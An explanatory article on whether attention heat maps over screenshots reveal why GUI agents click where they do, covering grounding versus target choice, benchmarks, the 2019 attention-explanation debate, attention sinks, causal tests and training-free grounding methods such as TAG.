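# What attention maps over screenshots show about where computer-use agents click

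## From a screenshot to a click: how the agents work

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It takes in screenshots and responds with actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Most such agents build on vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images and text together. Inside these networks, numbers called attention weights measure how strongly one part of the computation draws on each small square of the screenshot. Researchers can display the weights over the screenshot as a heat map, and several methods now use such a map to choose where to click.

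When an attention map highlights the button that an agent then clicks, that attention may be the reason for the click. It may also show only where the button is on the screen, with the agent having already chosen it for reasons that aren't in the map. To tell which is the case, we need to know what happens between the screenshot and the click.

### One step of the loop

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write a single step as

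$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here g is the user's goal, o_t the current view of the interface, m_t what the agent retains from earlier steps, and a_t the next action. The policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and the tilde means that the agent samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different clicks. The view may include a web page's code or other structured data, but heat maps over screenshots concern agents that work from the picture. After each action, the interface changes, the agent takes a new screenshot, and the process repeats.

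Suppose a user asks an agent to pay for a lamp in an online shop, and the history records that the lamp is already in the basket. The model receives the goal, the history and the screenshot, and generates text. The text often starts with a short thought, such as "The lamp is in the basket, so I should open the cart with the icon at the top right." The model then writes an action with a position, such as click(x=0.93, y=0.05), where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, this position is 1786 pixels from the left and 54 from the top. A small program outside the model turns this action into a mouse click.

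Producing that line involved two tasks, target choice and grounding. Target choice is deciding which element to act on, given the goal, such as the cart icon rather than the search box. Grounding is finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it as mapping a textual description of an element to its coordinates, which presupposes that the element has already been chosen. If an agent opens the wish list when it should open the cart, it has chosen the wrong target, even if it clicks the wish list accurately. A grounding error occurs when the agent's thought names the cart icon but its click lands ten pixels to the left of it.

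The click alone does not always show which of these went wrong. In an example from *MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), UI-Venus-Ground-7B, a model trained for grounding, was told to select the comparison checkbox for a storage table on a furniture shop's page. It clicked the product's picture instead. This was a grounding failure because the instruction had named the target, but the click looks the same as one where the model chose the wrong target.

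Some agents use one model for everything. In others, a general vision-language model acts as planner and writes a short instruction such as "click the cart icon", and a separate grounding model turns the instruction into a position. The planner can also help find the element. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents ScreenSeekeR, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes areas of the screen where the element probably lies, using knowledge such as the fact that a "new" button tends to be near a "delete" button. The grounding model OS-Atlas-7B then searches the cropped areas, and GPT-4o checks what it finds.

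Splitting the agent into a planner and a grounding model limits what a heat map can show. If the planner has written "click the cart icon", it chose the target in a separate network, so the grounding model's maps can't show how that choice was made. A one-model agent chooses the target and locates it using the same layers, so its maps could in principle carry traces of either step.

### Patches, tokens and heads

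A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. An agent that writes its click as text therefore generates the position token by token, just as it generates its thought. This is called coordinate generation, and most agents have worked this way.

The screenshot enters in a different form. A vision encoder, the part of the network that handles images, cuts it into patches, often 28 by 28 pixels, and turns each patch into one visual token: a long list of numbers, or vector. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot yields about 2,600 of them. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper from Microsoft and two universities, points out the mismatch: the model must name a position to within a few pixels although it perceives the screen in coarse squares. (The paper's own remedy is an action head, an added module that scores patches directly.)

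Visual tokens and text tokens then form one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, using attention to move information from one token to another. A layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and therefore its own map. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model used in much of the research, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which makes 784 maps for every token it generates. Showing a single attention map for a click therefore requires picking one head or averaging over several.

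Within one head, the token that is gathering information has a query vector q. Every patch i has a key vector k_i of the same length d. The head computes a score for each patch and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The product of query and key is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one. The head then mixes a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the token that the query came from.

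A toy version of the shop page makes this concrete. Let the page have four elements, each filling exactly one patch: a cart icon, a text link reading "Cart", a search box and the shop's logo. The instruction is "open the cart", and one head gives these scores:

| Element | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart icon | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.44 |
| Cart link | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.40 |
| Search box | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 |
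| Logo | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The exponentials add up to 16.72, and each weight is an exponential divided by that sum. A heat map would show two bright patches of nearly equal strength. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so the icon, which scores 0.1 higher than the link, gets about 11% more weight. In a real model the sum also includes the text tokens, so the patch weights add up to less than one. Researchers commonly rescale them to add up to one before drawing the map.

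Token order also matters, because these models generate text one token at a time and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. By the time the model generates the first digit of the x-coordinate, the words "cart icon" from the thought are already in the sequence, so the computation behind that digit can draw on them as well as the screenshot. The last token of the instruction comes before the thought and cannot draw on it.

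Two maps from the same click can therefore differ greatly. Suppose the written thought raises the cart icon's score from 2.0 to 4.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The icon's weight rises to 0.85 and the link's falls to 0.10. Anyone who looked only at this later map would see one bright patch and could not tell that the two weights had been nearly equal. The order of the prompt also affects how the language model represents the patches. If the screenshot comes before the instruction, the model builds its representation of each patch without access to the instruction and can match words to patches only in the tokens that follow.

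### How researchers score a click

The usual measure is element accuracy, the share of clicks that fall inside the target's bounding box, a rectangle that annotators draw around it. When a model outputs a box of its own, Li and colleagues take the centre of that box as the click. A click one pixel outside the target's box counts the same as a click on the far side of the screen.

ScreenSpot, an early and still common test, has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) explains that ScreenSpot-v2, which is the same size, corrects annotation errors in the original. Both tests now leave little room for improvement. A method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) brings the open model Qwen3-VL to 91.1% on ScreenSpot and 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, and the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) reaches 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2.

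ScreenSpot-Pro is harder, mainly because its targets are tiny. Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to capture their screens during their ordinary work. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a target of average size would cover about two patches in ScreenSpot-Pro and more than fifty in ScreenSpot.

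At least two annotators also reviewed every instruction and resolved ambiguities until only one target remained. This is sensible for scoring, but it removes cases like the toy shop, where the icon and the link would both open the cart. A high score on such a test is therefore much stronger evidence of good grounding than of good target choice.

OSWorld-G covers desktop screens and has a companion, OSWorld-G-Refine, with reworded instructions. The wording affects scores a lot. In Chen and colleagues' runs, UI-Venus-Ground-7B scored 54.1% on the original and 63.1% on the refined version.

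Mind2Web, which is built from tasks on websites, comes a little closer to testing how models choose a target. Chen and colleagues used its individual steps as a grounding test in two forms. One gave only a description of the element, and the other added the user's whole task. With the task added, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 69.0% to 58.6%, while UI-Venus-Ground-7B's fell only from 75.7% to 74.4%. Since both forms included the description, the added task presumably drew some of the general model's clicks towards other elements related to the task.

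Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen very fast. OS-Atlas-7B was the best model when the test appeared in 2025. The figures for the commercial models are scores without tools, taken from the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026.

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| OS-Atlas-7B with ScreenSeekeR | 48.1% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
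| UI-Venus-72B with repeated zooming | 73.1% | Jiang and colleagues, December 2025 |
| GroundAnything | 75.96% | *GroundAnything*, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI, September 2026 |

*GroundAnything* measured GPT-6 Astra separately and got 93.17%, so OpenAI's own report is not the only evidence for the top score. OpenAI has since released a successor (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026), so the 92.7% is best read as the top score as of September.

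An agent that gets nine clicks in ten right on a static test can still fail at a task that takes hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5, among the top performers, scored 75.7%. Clicking errors were one of the distinct kinds of failure found across the models.

### Which models outsiders can look inside

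Drawing an attention map requires running the model and recording its queries and keys, or the weights computed from them, layer by layer. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, such as Qwen2.5-VL or UI-Venus. Outsiders can't do it with the leading commercial agents. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its API and two cloud platforms, but customers get only the model's actions and text, not its internal weights. Outside researchers can therefore count how often such an agent hits the target but can't see where its attention lay when it did.

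Research on attention maps therefore rests mostly on weaker models. Chen and colleagues measured ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 23.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 50.3% for UI-Venus-Ground-7B, both without added search methods. Most of the experiments also use short instructions that name or imply a single target. For now, only the developer of a model that hits more than nine targets in ten can check whether its attention heads behave the same way.

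## What it would take for attention to explain a click

People can conclude three things from a heat map that is bright over the cart icon: that the instruction refers to the icon, that the agent will click it, or, most ambitiously, that the attention shown there is why the agent chose it. The first conclusion is about the screen, the second about the agent's behaviour, and the third about the cause of that behaviour. It is easy to mistake evidence for one conclusion for evidence for another.

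### Three claims and how each could fail

The location claim is that the map marks where the target is. One test is whether the patch with the highest weight lies inside the target's box. In the toy shop, the instruction is "open the cart" and the cart icon has the highest weight, 0.44, so the map passes. But a head that gave the top right corner the highest weight on every page would also pass, because the cart icon is there. A better test keeps the screenshot and changes the instruction. If the instruction becomes "search for a lamp" and the cart icon still has the highest weight, the location claim is false for that head.

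The evidence is good for some heads. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the maps of three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that they did not train further. The combined map scored 86.5 at finding described objects in RefCOCO photographs, against 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model trained to output positions. The average over all heads was sparse and noisy. This experiment supports only the location claim, because the model was told which object to find and did not have to choose one.

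The prediction claim is that the map shows where the agent will click, even when it clicks the wrong thing. Correct clicks can't test this, because the target and the click are in the same place. If an agent hits the target nine times in ten, a map that always marked the target would match nine clicks in ten, even if it had no connection to the agent's behaviour. The claim has to be tested on mistakes, such as when the agent should open the cart but clicks the search box. The map predicted that click if it peaks on the search box, but not if it peaks on the cart icon, where it only marks the correct target.

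The explanation claim is that the map shows what made the agent choose that element. This requires a faithful explanation, one that names what actually produced the decision, so that changing that cause changes the decision. Testing for this requires an intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output. In the toy shop, we could set the icon's weight to zero and rescale the other three. The link's weight then rises from 0.40 to 0.72, and if the claim is right, the click should move to the link. Setting the logo's weight to zero instead should leave the click where it was. If the icon's weight is zero and the agent still clicks it, that head's map did not produce the click.

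Even if the click moves, the result may concern only grounding. If the agent's written thought has already named the cart icon, for example, blocking attention to the icon may make the agent miss only because it can't find the icon. To test target choice, the intervention has to come before the model settles on an element, and it should lead to a click on another sensible element rather than on empty space.

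### The dispute of 2019

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text models far simpler than today's agents. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. An attention layer then passed a weighted sum of the resulting word vectors to a classifier. Researchers therefore had one obvious attention map to examine, and its weights fed almost directly into the prediction.

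Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first, they compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output shifts when a word's input changes very slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correspondence. The average was about 0.44 on film reviews. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handled each word separately, the averages rose to about 0.68 on the film reviews and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on the newsgroup posts.

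For the second, they searched for replacement weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here α stands for the original weights and α̃ for the replacements. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different they are and has a maximum of about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far the prediction ŷ moved, which for classification could be at most ε = 0.01. The search often found replacements with a JSD close to the maximum. In one film review that the model had classified as negative, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the replacements emphasised "was", but the output was essentially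 the same. Someone who saw only the second heat map might conclude that "was" had made the review negative.

There were exceptions, such as when the model judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those notes were very precise indicators, so the model could not make the same prediction from other words. Clicking may be closer to this case than to film reviews, because the target usually covers a few patches out of thousands. That is a reason to expect attention to matter for grounding, but it still needs testing.

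In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a lower standard, testing only whether higher weights went to the vectors that mattered more to the rest of the computation. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. Across four datasets of questions and reviews, removing the item with the highest weight changed between 9% and 14% of decisions, compared with between 2% and 5% for a random item. The top item mattered more than a random one, but in most cases the model reached the same decision without it.

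*Is Attention Interpretable?* removed items one after another, ranked by either attention or gradient, until the model's decision changed. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder (a layer that mixes information between words), ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the texts. The encoder seems to be part of the reason, because in the models without one, the paper reports that attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.

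Vision-language models mix a great deal of information between patches. By the time a late layer attends to the patch at the cart icon, the vision encoder and earlier layers have added information from other parts of the screenshot to that patch's representation. A high attention weight on the patch is therefore not quite the same as a high weight on the pixels under the bright spot in the attention map.

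Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had built their test. A trained part of the model computes the weights, and replacing them can produce combinations that the model would never have reached itself. The search could also pick new weights for each text separately. With an average of 179 words per film review and a single output number to match, many different sets of weights would work. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

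They first forced the model to weight all words equally. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a dataset can't settle the dispute because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied without anyone trying to change them. On one class of the diabetes data, the weights already varied a lot, which makes the replacement weights found there less surprising.

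Their more demanding test was to train a complete second model that imitated the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked. On the IMDb film reviews, a second model had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original's attention and an F1 score of 0.906, against the original's 0.902. But the new weights were mostly poor guides for anything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a simple network that handled each word without its context, and measured how well that network then performed:

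| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia data, the original weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives. They highlighted words that matter to the task, which is roughly what a heat map over a screen must do for the location claim to hold. The explanation claim has less support. A model could still reach the same predictions with quite different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. They distinguished faithful explanations, which describe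 what the model did, from plausible ones, which make sense to a person but may not be faithful.

### Bright patches that have no bearing on the instruction

Heat maps over images have a further problem, the attention sink: a token that draws a lot of weight without carrying relevant content. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that the image tokens with high weights fall into two clearly separate groups. Some belong to relevant parts of the image. The others are sinks, recognisable by extreme values in a few fixed entries of their vectors. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) gives the test as

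$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2}}$$

where x is the token's vector, D is its length and the denominator is the typical size of its entries. A token counts as a sink if φ exceeds 20. In a model built on the language model LLaMA-2 7B, the entries to check are numbers 1415 and 2533. The marker that opens every text has extreme values in the same entries, and it too is a sink.

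According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the language model makes little use of the vision encoder's sinks and develops separate ones. The tokens that become the language model's sinks are nearly identical from one image to the next, with a similarity above 0.95, before the model's first layer processes them. Whether a token becomes a sink seems to depend little on what the image shows at that spot.

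Suppose the patch with the shop's logo is a sink and its score rises from 0 to 3.0. The logo then takes 56% of the weight, and the cart icon's share falls from 44% to 21%. A reader of this heat map would think the agent was about to click the logo. Changing the instruction is a useful check here too, because a patch that stays bright for every instruction isn't marking the target of any of them.

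### Causal tests on vision-language models

Mistakes test the claim that attention predicts clicks, and when vision-language models make mistakes, their attention often doesn't match their output. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper layers attend to small regions containing the evidence for an answer, often even when the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes some failures in which attention misses the relevant region and others in which it lands on the right region but the model's text gives that region the wrong attribute. The models in both papers answered questions rather than clicking. An agent that failed in the second way would have an attention map that peaked on the correct target, such as a cart icon, but would click somewhere else.

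A sharply focused attention map doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between how widely attention was spread and whether the answer was correct was −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, one model wrongly answered no, even though its attention was highly concentrated.

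Mann and colleagues also hid the top 30% of attended patches, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. They take this as evidence that attention is causally necessary. But their main text includes no comparison with hiding an equal number of random patches, so some of the loss may come from covering so much of the picture. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes that comparison. Its model scored 83.8% on V\* Bench, a test of small details in large images, but 77.7% with random regions hidden and 36.5% with the most attended regions hidden.

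That effect is large and well controlled, but it doesn't show that attention produced the answers. Hiding part of an image removes that evidence from the whole model. Accuracy would also have fallen if a separate object detector had picked the regions to hide and they contained the objects the questions were about, even though the detector played no part in the model's answers. Likewise, an agent can't click a cart icon that someone has painted over, whatever its attention map looked like before. Tests of this kind show that the map marks something the model needs. Testing whether the attention itself produced the answer requires changing the attention while keeping the image the same.

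Some heat maps fail even the tests that use the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined heat maps from medical models that interpret chest X-rays. It checked whether they overlapped more with boxes around the finding than with shifted or random boxes, and whether they matched outlines drawn by radiologists. It also hid each image's 256 patches one at a time to see whether the patches brightest on the heat map affected the answer most. Every vision-language model it tested failed at least one of the three checks. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the checks can be passed.

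An attacker can also systematically alter a heat map without changing the model's prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* showed this for models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Jain and Wallace had done much the same by editing attention weights directly.

The best evidence that attention can control an output comes from comic strips. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, about each panel of six-panel strips in turn. They gave every head a score:

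$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A_{k,k} is the weight that the head puts on panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that attends to the same panel whatever the question scores poorly, because that panel is the right one for only one question in six. The 100 highest-scoring heads were the gaze heads. Gandikota and Bau then raised the attention scores of one chosen panel in those heads and lowered the scores of the others, without changing the image or the question. The model described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same change to random heads did not redirect the answer, and applying it to all heads reduced the output to junk.

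They repeated the experiment with the kind of heads that Kang and colleagues had used to locate objects. Those heads steered the answer better than chance but less well than the gaze heads. So a head that maps the locations of objects very well may influence the output less than a head that is harder to find. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) similarly found in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* that locating an object and classifying it depend on largely distinct sets of heads.

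A head can control the output without making the choice. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, gave the same model strips of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" Using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another, they found that the model picks the panel while processing the word "star" in the question. Copying the output of 16 heads at that word made the model give the letter at the other run's location in 85.9% of cases, against at most 0.1% for random heads. Other heads then pass the location on to the point where the answer begins, where the gaze heads use it to retrieve the letter.

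In this task, redirecting the gaze heads can change the answer, so their attention is a cause of the output. But the panel is picked before those heads retrieve anything, so their map shows a choice the model has already made. The experiment used letters in simple strips and involved no clicking. If GUI agents work the same way, a map taken as the agent writes its coordinates would mostly concern grounding. Evidence about the choice of target would have to come from earlier tokens, in the instruction or the written thought.

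### When the map is itself the output

Some GUI agents avoid part of this problem by using the attention map to choose where to click. According to *Look Where You're Told*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues, these agents compute the map just as an ordinary attention head does. The query is a vector z that represents the instruction, and the keys come from a set of patch vectors, Z. In the simplest version, the agent clicks the patch with the highest weight.

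When a model clicks wherever its attention peaks, attention necessarily predicts the click, whether the click is right or wrong. Jain and Wallace allowed for such designs, noting that when a model explicitly selects a few inputs and predicts from those alone, the selected inputs are responsible for the output "by construction". Their test, which looks for different attention weights that leave the output unchanged, is also much weaker against these designs, because weights that move the peak also move the click.

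The guarantee covers only the peak, so in the toy shop, weights of 0.44 for the icon and 0.40 for the link lead to the same click as weights of 0.85 and 0.10. The link's 0.40 could be a trace of deliberation, in which the model represents several candidates and compares them before choosing one. It could equally come from the icon and the link having similar vectors because both relate to carts, and the click would be the same in either case.

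Nor does the construction explain why the peak fell where it did. The icon won because its score was 2.0 and the link's was 1.9, but this only restates the result in numbers. The cause lies in whatever shaped z and Z. It might be the picture of a cart, or it might be the position at the top right, if the targets in the training screenshots were often there. Kim and colleagues raise this concern about agents that learn only from boxes drawn around the targets. The resulting attention may reflect such accidental regularities, they argue, and these are unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar software. (Their remedy, Attention Cycle-Consistency, is an addition to training that ties the map more closely to the instruction.)

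A heat map that peaks on the cart icon could come from a model responding to the icon's appearance or from one responding to its position at the top right of the page. To tell which, a researcher could swap the icon with the logo at the other end of the page and repeat the instruction. If the peak moves with the icon, the model was responding to its appearance. If the peak stays at the top right and the agent now clicks the logo, the model was responding to position.

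## Locating elements from attention without extra training

A general vision-language model computes attention maps for every token it reads or writes, so the easiest way to turn attention into a click is to pick some of those maps and click where they are brightest, with no further training. These methods mostly test the location claim, that a map marks where the target is. They have also shown that the map often marks the right element on screens where the same model writes the wrong coordinates when asked for them.

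### TAG, step by step

*Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to interfaces with a method called Tuning-free Attention-driven Grounding (TAG). TAG uses MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model with 8.5 billion parameters. A compression module between the model's vision encoder and its language model condenses thousands of image patches into a fixed number of visual tokens. The language model attends to these tokens instead of the patches, so TAG has to trace the attention back through the compression module to locate it on the screen.

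TAG first prompts the model to describe the element needed for the request. For the request "take a photo as input", the model should name the camera button, which the request only implies. TAG then examines the attention from each of the description's T tokens.

The language model has 1,024 heads, and many of them send a given word to the wrong part of the screen. For each word j, TAG ranks the heads by how much weight they give to the image as a whole:

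$$S_{k,j} = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} A_{k,j,q}$$

Here A_{k,j,q} is the weight that head k gives from word j to compressed token q, and Q is the number of compressed tokens. TAG keeps the ten heads with the largest sums. It repeats the ranking for every word, because the best heads differ from word to word. Three more operations produce the map:

$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_{k,j} A_{k,j}, \qquad R_j = \bar{A}_j \, A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_j$$

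The first step combines the N = 1,024 heads, with α equal to 1 for the ten that TAG kept and 0 for the rest. The second maps the result back to the patches using A_cross, which records how strongly each compressed token attended to each patch. The third averages over the words.

To illustrate the middle step, suppose 0.7 of the attention from the word "cart" goes to one compressed token and 0.3 to another. The first token got 0.6 of its content from the cart icon and 0.1 from the text link, and the second got 0.1 from the icon and 0.5 from the link. The icon's score is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the link's is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

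Finally, TAG gives every pixel the score of its patch, discards pixels that score below 0.5, and groups the rest into connected regions. It clicks the centre of the region with the highest average score.

### What TAG found in 2024

Xu and colleagues first tested location alone. They cropped screenshots of 104 website homepages to ten different shapes and asked the model to locate a piece of text given in the request. For comparison, the same model wrote the coordinates of a box's corners, and the centre of the box counted as the click.

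| Screenshot shape (width to height) | Written coordinates | TAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 17.2% | 86.1% |
| 9:19 | 15.9% | 80.2% |
| 4:3 | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| 16:9 | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| 4:1 | 59.2% | 88.0% |
| Average of all ten shapes | 48.1% | 84.5% |

On ordinary monitor shapes, the boxes the model wrote were almost as accurate as the attention map. On tall screenshots, the boxes became far less accurate while the map stayed reliable, so the model's attention indicated locations that its written coordinates missed. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few images of such shapes in training. The model writes positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 for each side of the image, so the same number stands for a different distance in pixels on each shape, a conversion that the map doesn't need.

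On ScreenSpot, the average over the six categories of target rose from 36.0% with written coordinates to 54.8%. SeeClick, a model that its developers had fine-tuned on interfaces, scored 53.4%. (Later papers list TAG at 57.5%, apparently because they weight each category by its number of instructions.) All of these scores are far below today's, but the breakdown is still informative:

| Method | Mobile text | Mobile icons | Desktop text | Desktop icons |
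|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 40.3% | 14.0% | 62.4% | 12.1% |
| Attention map, neither refinement | 71.8% | 27.1% | 73.2% | 20.0% |
| Map with selected words | 86.4% | 28.4% | 77.3% | 24.3% |
| Map with ten heads per word | 80.9% | 27.5% | 78.8% | 25.0% |
| Map with both (TAG) | 88.3% | 29.3% | 82.5% | 28.6% |

Most of the improvement on mobile text came from using an attention map at all, and the choice of words and attention heads added less. The gain was largest on phones, whose screenshots are usually tall, and smallest on web text, where accuracy rose only from 67.4% to 70.9%. This pattern would be expected if the model's written coordinates were failing on screenshots with unfamiliar shapes.

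TAG found fewer than three in ten icons, while SeeClick found 52.0% of the mobile icons. The word "cart" in a description can match the letters of a link that reads "Cart", but to find a cart icon the model has to connect the word with a small drawing. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had been trained on text recognition, which probably helped it much more with matching text than with finding icons.

The approach transferred only weakly to a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat. Accuracy at finding text on 4:3 screenshots rose from 2.7% to just 10.2%, so attention maps don't give accurate locations in every model.

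On Mind2Web, the model has to work out the next step from the user's overall goal, as well as locate the element to click. The prompt also listed the last four correct steps. TAG raised element accuracy from 15.7% to 24.3%, matching the score of SeeClick fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training data. About three clicks in four still missed, and the score doesn't separate wrong descriptions from wrong locations.

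TAG reads attention from words that the model has already written. The model chooses its target while generating those words, for example by turning "take a photo as input" into "camera button". TAG doesn't look at attention from that stage, so its map only locates the button and doesn't explain how the model chose it.

### Localization heads: three heads are enough

TAG's rule for picking heads is crude because it favors any head that gives the image a lot of weight, even if that weight falls on an attention sink. Kang and colleagues, whose three-head map of objects in photographs appeared earlier, added the criterion that the attention should form a compact patch.

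They measured compactness with spatial entropy. Take one head's map, mark every patch whose weight is above the map's mean, and group marked patches that touch into regions C_1 to C_N. Then

$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n)\log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m} |C_m|}$$

where |C_n| is the number of patches in region n. One region gives an entropy of 0, and many scattered regions of similar size give a high value.

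To find the heads, Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 photograph-description pairs through each model and recorded attention from the last text token. They dropped heads with little attention on the image, using a cut-off of 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each pair, they listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy, then counted how often each head made the list. A few heads appeared repeatedly, and the two most frequent in LLaVA-1.5-7B were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14.

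The top three heads became the localization heads for every later image. The method smooths their maps slightly, adds them together, marks the patches above the mean and draws a box around the largest region. Across ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using three heads gave the best average score for outlining objects (67.1, compared with 64.5 for one head and 58.9 for five).

Both criteria were necessary. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, heads that met both scored 87.2% at finding described objects, compared with 23.9% for heads selected by total attention alone and 31.3% for heads selected by entropy alone. Choosing the best heads separately for each image, instead of using the same heads for every image, lowered the score to 67.4%. A head can form a neat cluster in a single image around something the text never mentioned, but one that forms neat clusters across a thousand images is more likely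 to be following the text.

Methods that select for low entropy tend to discard maps that are split between candidates, which can hide signs of deliberation. In the toy shop, the first map gave the cart icon 0.44 and the text link 0.40, with much less on the other two elements. Both are above the mean of 0.25, so if they don't touch, they form two regions of equal size and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The later map gave the icon 0.85 and the link 0.10. Only the icon is above the mean, so there is one region and the entropy is 0. If the two maps came from different heads, the rule would favour the head that produced the later one.

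Neighbouring candidates can be hard to tell apart in an attention map because they merge into one region. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the third banana from the right, it failed, and the attention from one of its localization heads covered both the third and the fourth. Kang and colleagues interpret this as difficulty with exact location. It might also reflect two separate candidates, but a single map isn't enough to tell.

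### Trifuse: adding text recognition and icon captions

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trifuse*, applied spatial entropy to screenshots. They argue that attention-based clicking fails more from a lack of firm spatial reference points than from a poor understanding of the screen. They also argue that interfaces offer reference points that photographs mostly lack, namely readable text and recognisable icons. Trifuse therefore combines three heat maps.

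Trifuse takes its attention map from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It picks the one word of the instruction whose vector best matches the image patches, then keeps the six heads with the lowest spatial entropy for that word. Unlike TAG, it reads attention from the instruction itself, before the model has written anything. We could in principle learn more about target choice from such a map if the goal were open-ended, but these benchmarks rarely include such goals.

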